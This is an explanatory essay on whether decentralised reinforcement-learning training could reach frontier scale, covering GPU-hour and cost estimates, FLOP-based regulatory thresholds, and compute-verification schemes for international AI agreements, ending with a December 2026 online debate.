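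To finish in 100 days, the project would need about 51,000 H100s, or 154,000 if each were available for only eight hours a day. INTELLECT-2, the largest RL run of this kind so far, used more than 800 machines. It took an estimated 13,000 to 95,000 GPU-hours, and Grok 4's RL would take between 1,300 and 9,500 times as many.

The contributors also need a reason to take part. At the electricity prices Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, powering an H100 in a data centre costs 10 to 25 cents an hour, while the owner can rent it out for about $2 an hour. Owners who contributed 123 million hours would spend $12 million to $31 million on electricity and give up $246 million in rent. An owner whose chip would otherwise sit idle pays only for electricity, but few people leave H100s idle. If the project pays the market rate, it spends as much on compute as any other developer. It could instead promise contributors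 a share of later revenue, but they would then be investing their GPU-hours and would want to know whether the model can earn back what they put in.

Pooling strangers' machines suits open-weight projects best. Each contributor needs a copy of the weights, so a company that wants to keep its model secret can't easily pool machines this way. Developers also need to trust contributors to run the right model, but INTELLECT-2 showed that a developer can check this with little compute.

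Machines also leave and rejoin the pool. Ruan and colleagues estimate that cloud providers take back several percent of interruptible H100s every hour. At 3%, a pool of 10,000 would lose 300 an hour. Their system, AuroraRL, handles this by letting a returning machine download only the weight changes it missed. The trainer accepts a rollout only if it arrives in time and comes from the right version of the model.

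Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how large networks of contributed computers could become, mostly for pretraining. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at 9e17 FLOP per second, about a 300th of the speed of a frontier data centre. At that speed, a 1e26-FLOP run would take three and a half years.

Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate what is possible. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at less than three times Templar's speed, enough for about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network, which pays its contributors, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same investment in AI chips would support a run of about 3e27 FLOP, roughly 150 times the Folding@home figure. If these networks are a fair guide, a network that relies on volunteers will stay well below the frontier, and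 one that pays its contributors needs a source of income as dependable as Bitcoin's.

Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. Epoch AI thinks this could continue for three to six years, but doesn't expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. This makes a fixed target for decentralised training look closer than it did in Epoch AI's comparison with Grok 4. The largest decentralised runs had reached about 6e23 FLOP by the end of 2025. If they kept growing 20-fold a year, they would pass 1e26 in the autumn of 2027. The resulting models would probably still be weaker than those Claude models, because merging updates from many separate trainers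 wastes some of the compute. Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests that 10,000 trainers would need about six times as many FLOP for the same result. RL rollouts avoid this loss because the machines that write them don't update the weights. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the same news report.

### Does dispersal open up frontier training?

Companies that build decentralised networks tend to think that being able to run reinforcement learning anywhere helps those who cannot pay for it. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker" to training AI on volunteers' machines. That claim has held up fairly well, since Pluralis and others have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet. Gensyn wants to pool hardware because, it says, frontier training has become too expensive for all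 but the biggest players. In *GPT Home*, it hopes that researchers could share their work openly again once they no longer had to recoup the cost of compute. Both companies have a commercial interest in decentralised training.

Epoch AI agrees that the engineering is probably feasible but doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough compute. The figures for Grok 4 support that doubt for frontier models, because a project of that size would need 123 million GPU-hours, and spreading the work out would make them only slightly cheaper.

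Epoch AI also expects decentralised projects to produce larger open models that aren't far behind the frontier, which seems right. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4e24 FLOP in total. Templar could supply that much compute in 51 days at its late-2025 speed, or in ten months if spreading the work made it six times less efficient. A network of contributed hardware could therefore, in principle, repeat within a year the training of a model that was among the best in the world when it came out in January 2025.

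There is little reason to repeat R1 itself, because anyone can download it. Being able to train such a model would matter more if companies stopped releasing open weights. It also matters for specialised models, which may not interest any large company and can need only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand GPU-hours of RL. Spreading the rollouts makes it easier to find chips for these models, and the bill is small enough that a modest discount or some donated hardware can make the training affordable.

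### Rules that count FLOP

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. The distinction also matters for regulation, because the two groups have such different budgets.

Some rules assume only that dangerous training is large. California's SB 53 applies to models above 1e26 FLOP, and the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a limit that legislators raised from $100 million, according to the California Assembly. The EU's guidelines offer a way to calculate a model's compute from its hardware:

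```
FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation
```

This formula doesn't include the chips' location, so spreading the same rollouts over twenty sites would not change the total. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of models for "sovereign AI", applies the formula to each stage of training and includes the 32 chips that ran a judge model during RL.

Because utilisation in RL is so low, a developer can spend heavily on it and add little to the compute count that regulators use. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the regimes it compared attaches duties to inference, so making a model stronger by letting it think longer doesn't count.

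Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes a lower threshold, which would cover developers that train models with more than 1e25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 1e25 cutoff would burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the compute used to train leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

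If the final law keeps Anthropic's second test, it would not cover the $10 million start-up or, at the spending they have disclosed, MiniMax and Z.ai, unless their AI revenue passed $500 million. If the law drops that test, the cutoff would include runs that cost as little as $19 million. Sacks's factor of 100 is consistent with outside guesses about Mythos, but most Claude models of 2026 exceeded the proposed cutoff by less than a factor of ten.

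A threshold with a spending test also leaves a gap. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. California may close this gap by other means. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment.

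### Agreements that watch large clusters

Proposals for international agreements often also depend on inspectors being able to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a run needing 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even modest progress in distributed training could then force inspectors to monitor many smaller sites very invasively. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information through verification as a drawback of its plan, and more inspections would increase that risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of centralised training "increasingly fragile" and warns that frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

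States and large companies with hundreds of millions of dollars gain most from dispersal, and they are also the developers that such an agreement most needs to bind. However, spending on that scale gives inspectors something to look for. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends registering clusters above set limits on speed or memory, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. Several of these measures rely on purchases, payments and employees, which a developer can't avoid by using more sites.

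Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, shows how much can depend on such tracking. It proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes two of its main parts: monitoring data centres to prove that nobody is secretly training more capable models, and making AI research public. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan calls for tracking 98.5% of chips and assumes that untrackable compute will take ten years to become a feasible route.

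Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If 1.5% of them were untracked, that would be 300,000. A 1e26-FLOP run takes about 140 million GPU-hours, half for pretraining and half for RL, so one developer with a tenth of the untracked chips could finish it in about six and a half months. The developer would first have to gain control of those chips, and the pretraining half would still need a large site with fast links.

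### The December 2026 debate

backslashN argued on LessWrong that Anthropic's disclosure was very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A can make better algorithms public only if inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less than 1e26 FLOP, unmonitored chips may already be enough, or soon will be. Another user replied that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's model assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

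IT之家 reports that McCandlish, who announced the figure, credits algorithms with much of the recent progress and thinks AI systems could speed up research on them even if training runs don't grow. So he wants rules to consider a model's abilities and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as compute. He also says an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the 1e26 threshold.

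Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP, as he assumes, and new methods have since made pretraining about three times as efficient, matching it would still take 1e26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. These numbers are guesses, but the point is sound, and a regime that misses an ordinary Claude model may still catch the models that most worry its designers.

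People also disagree about whether small, unmonitored developers could make full use of published algorithms. A participant in the online discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* defends the plan's focus on large data centres by arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a similar share to two scale-dependent changes, though on thin evidence. If the figure is right, open research would help a developer with few chips much less than it would help a state that can combine several medium-sized sites.

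Nesov's margin will also shrink. If matching Fable 5 now takes 1e26 FLOP and that requirement keeps falling threefold a year, it will reach 1e25 in about two years, or in one year if it falls tenfold a year.
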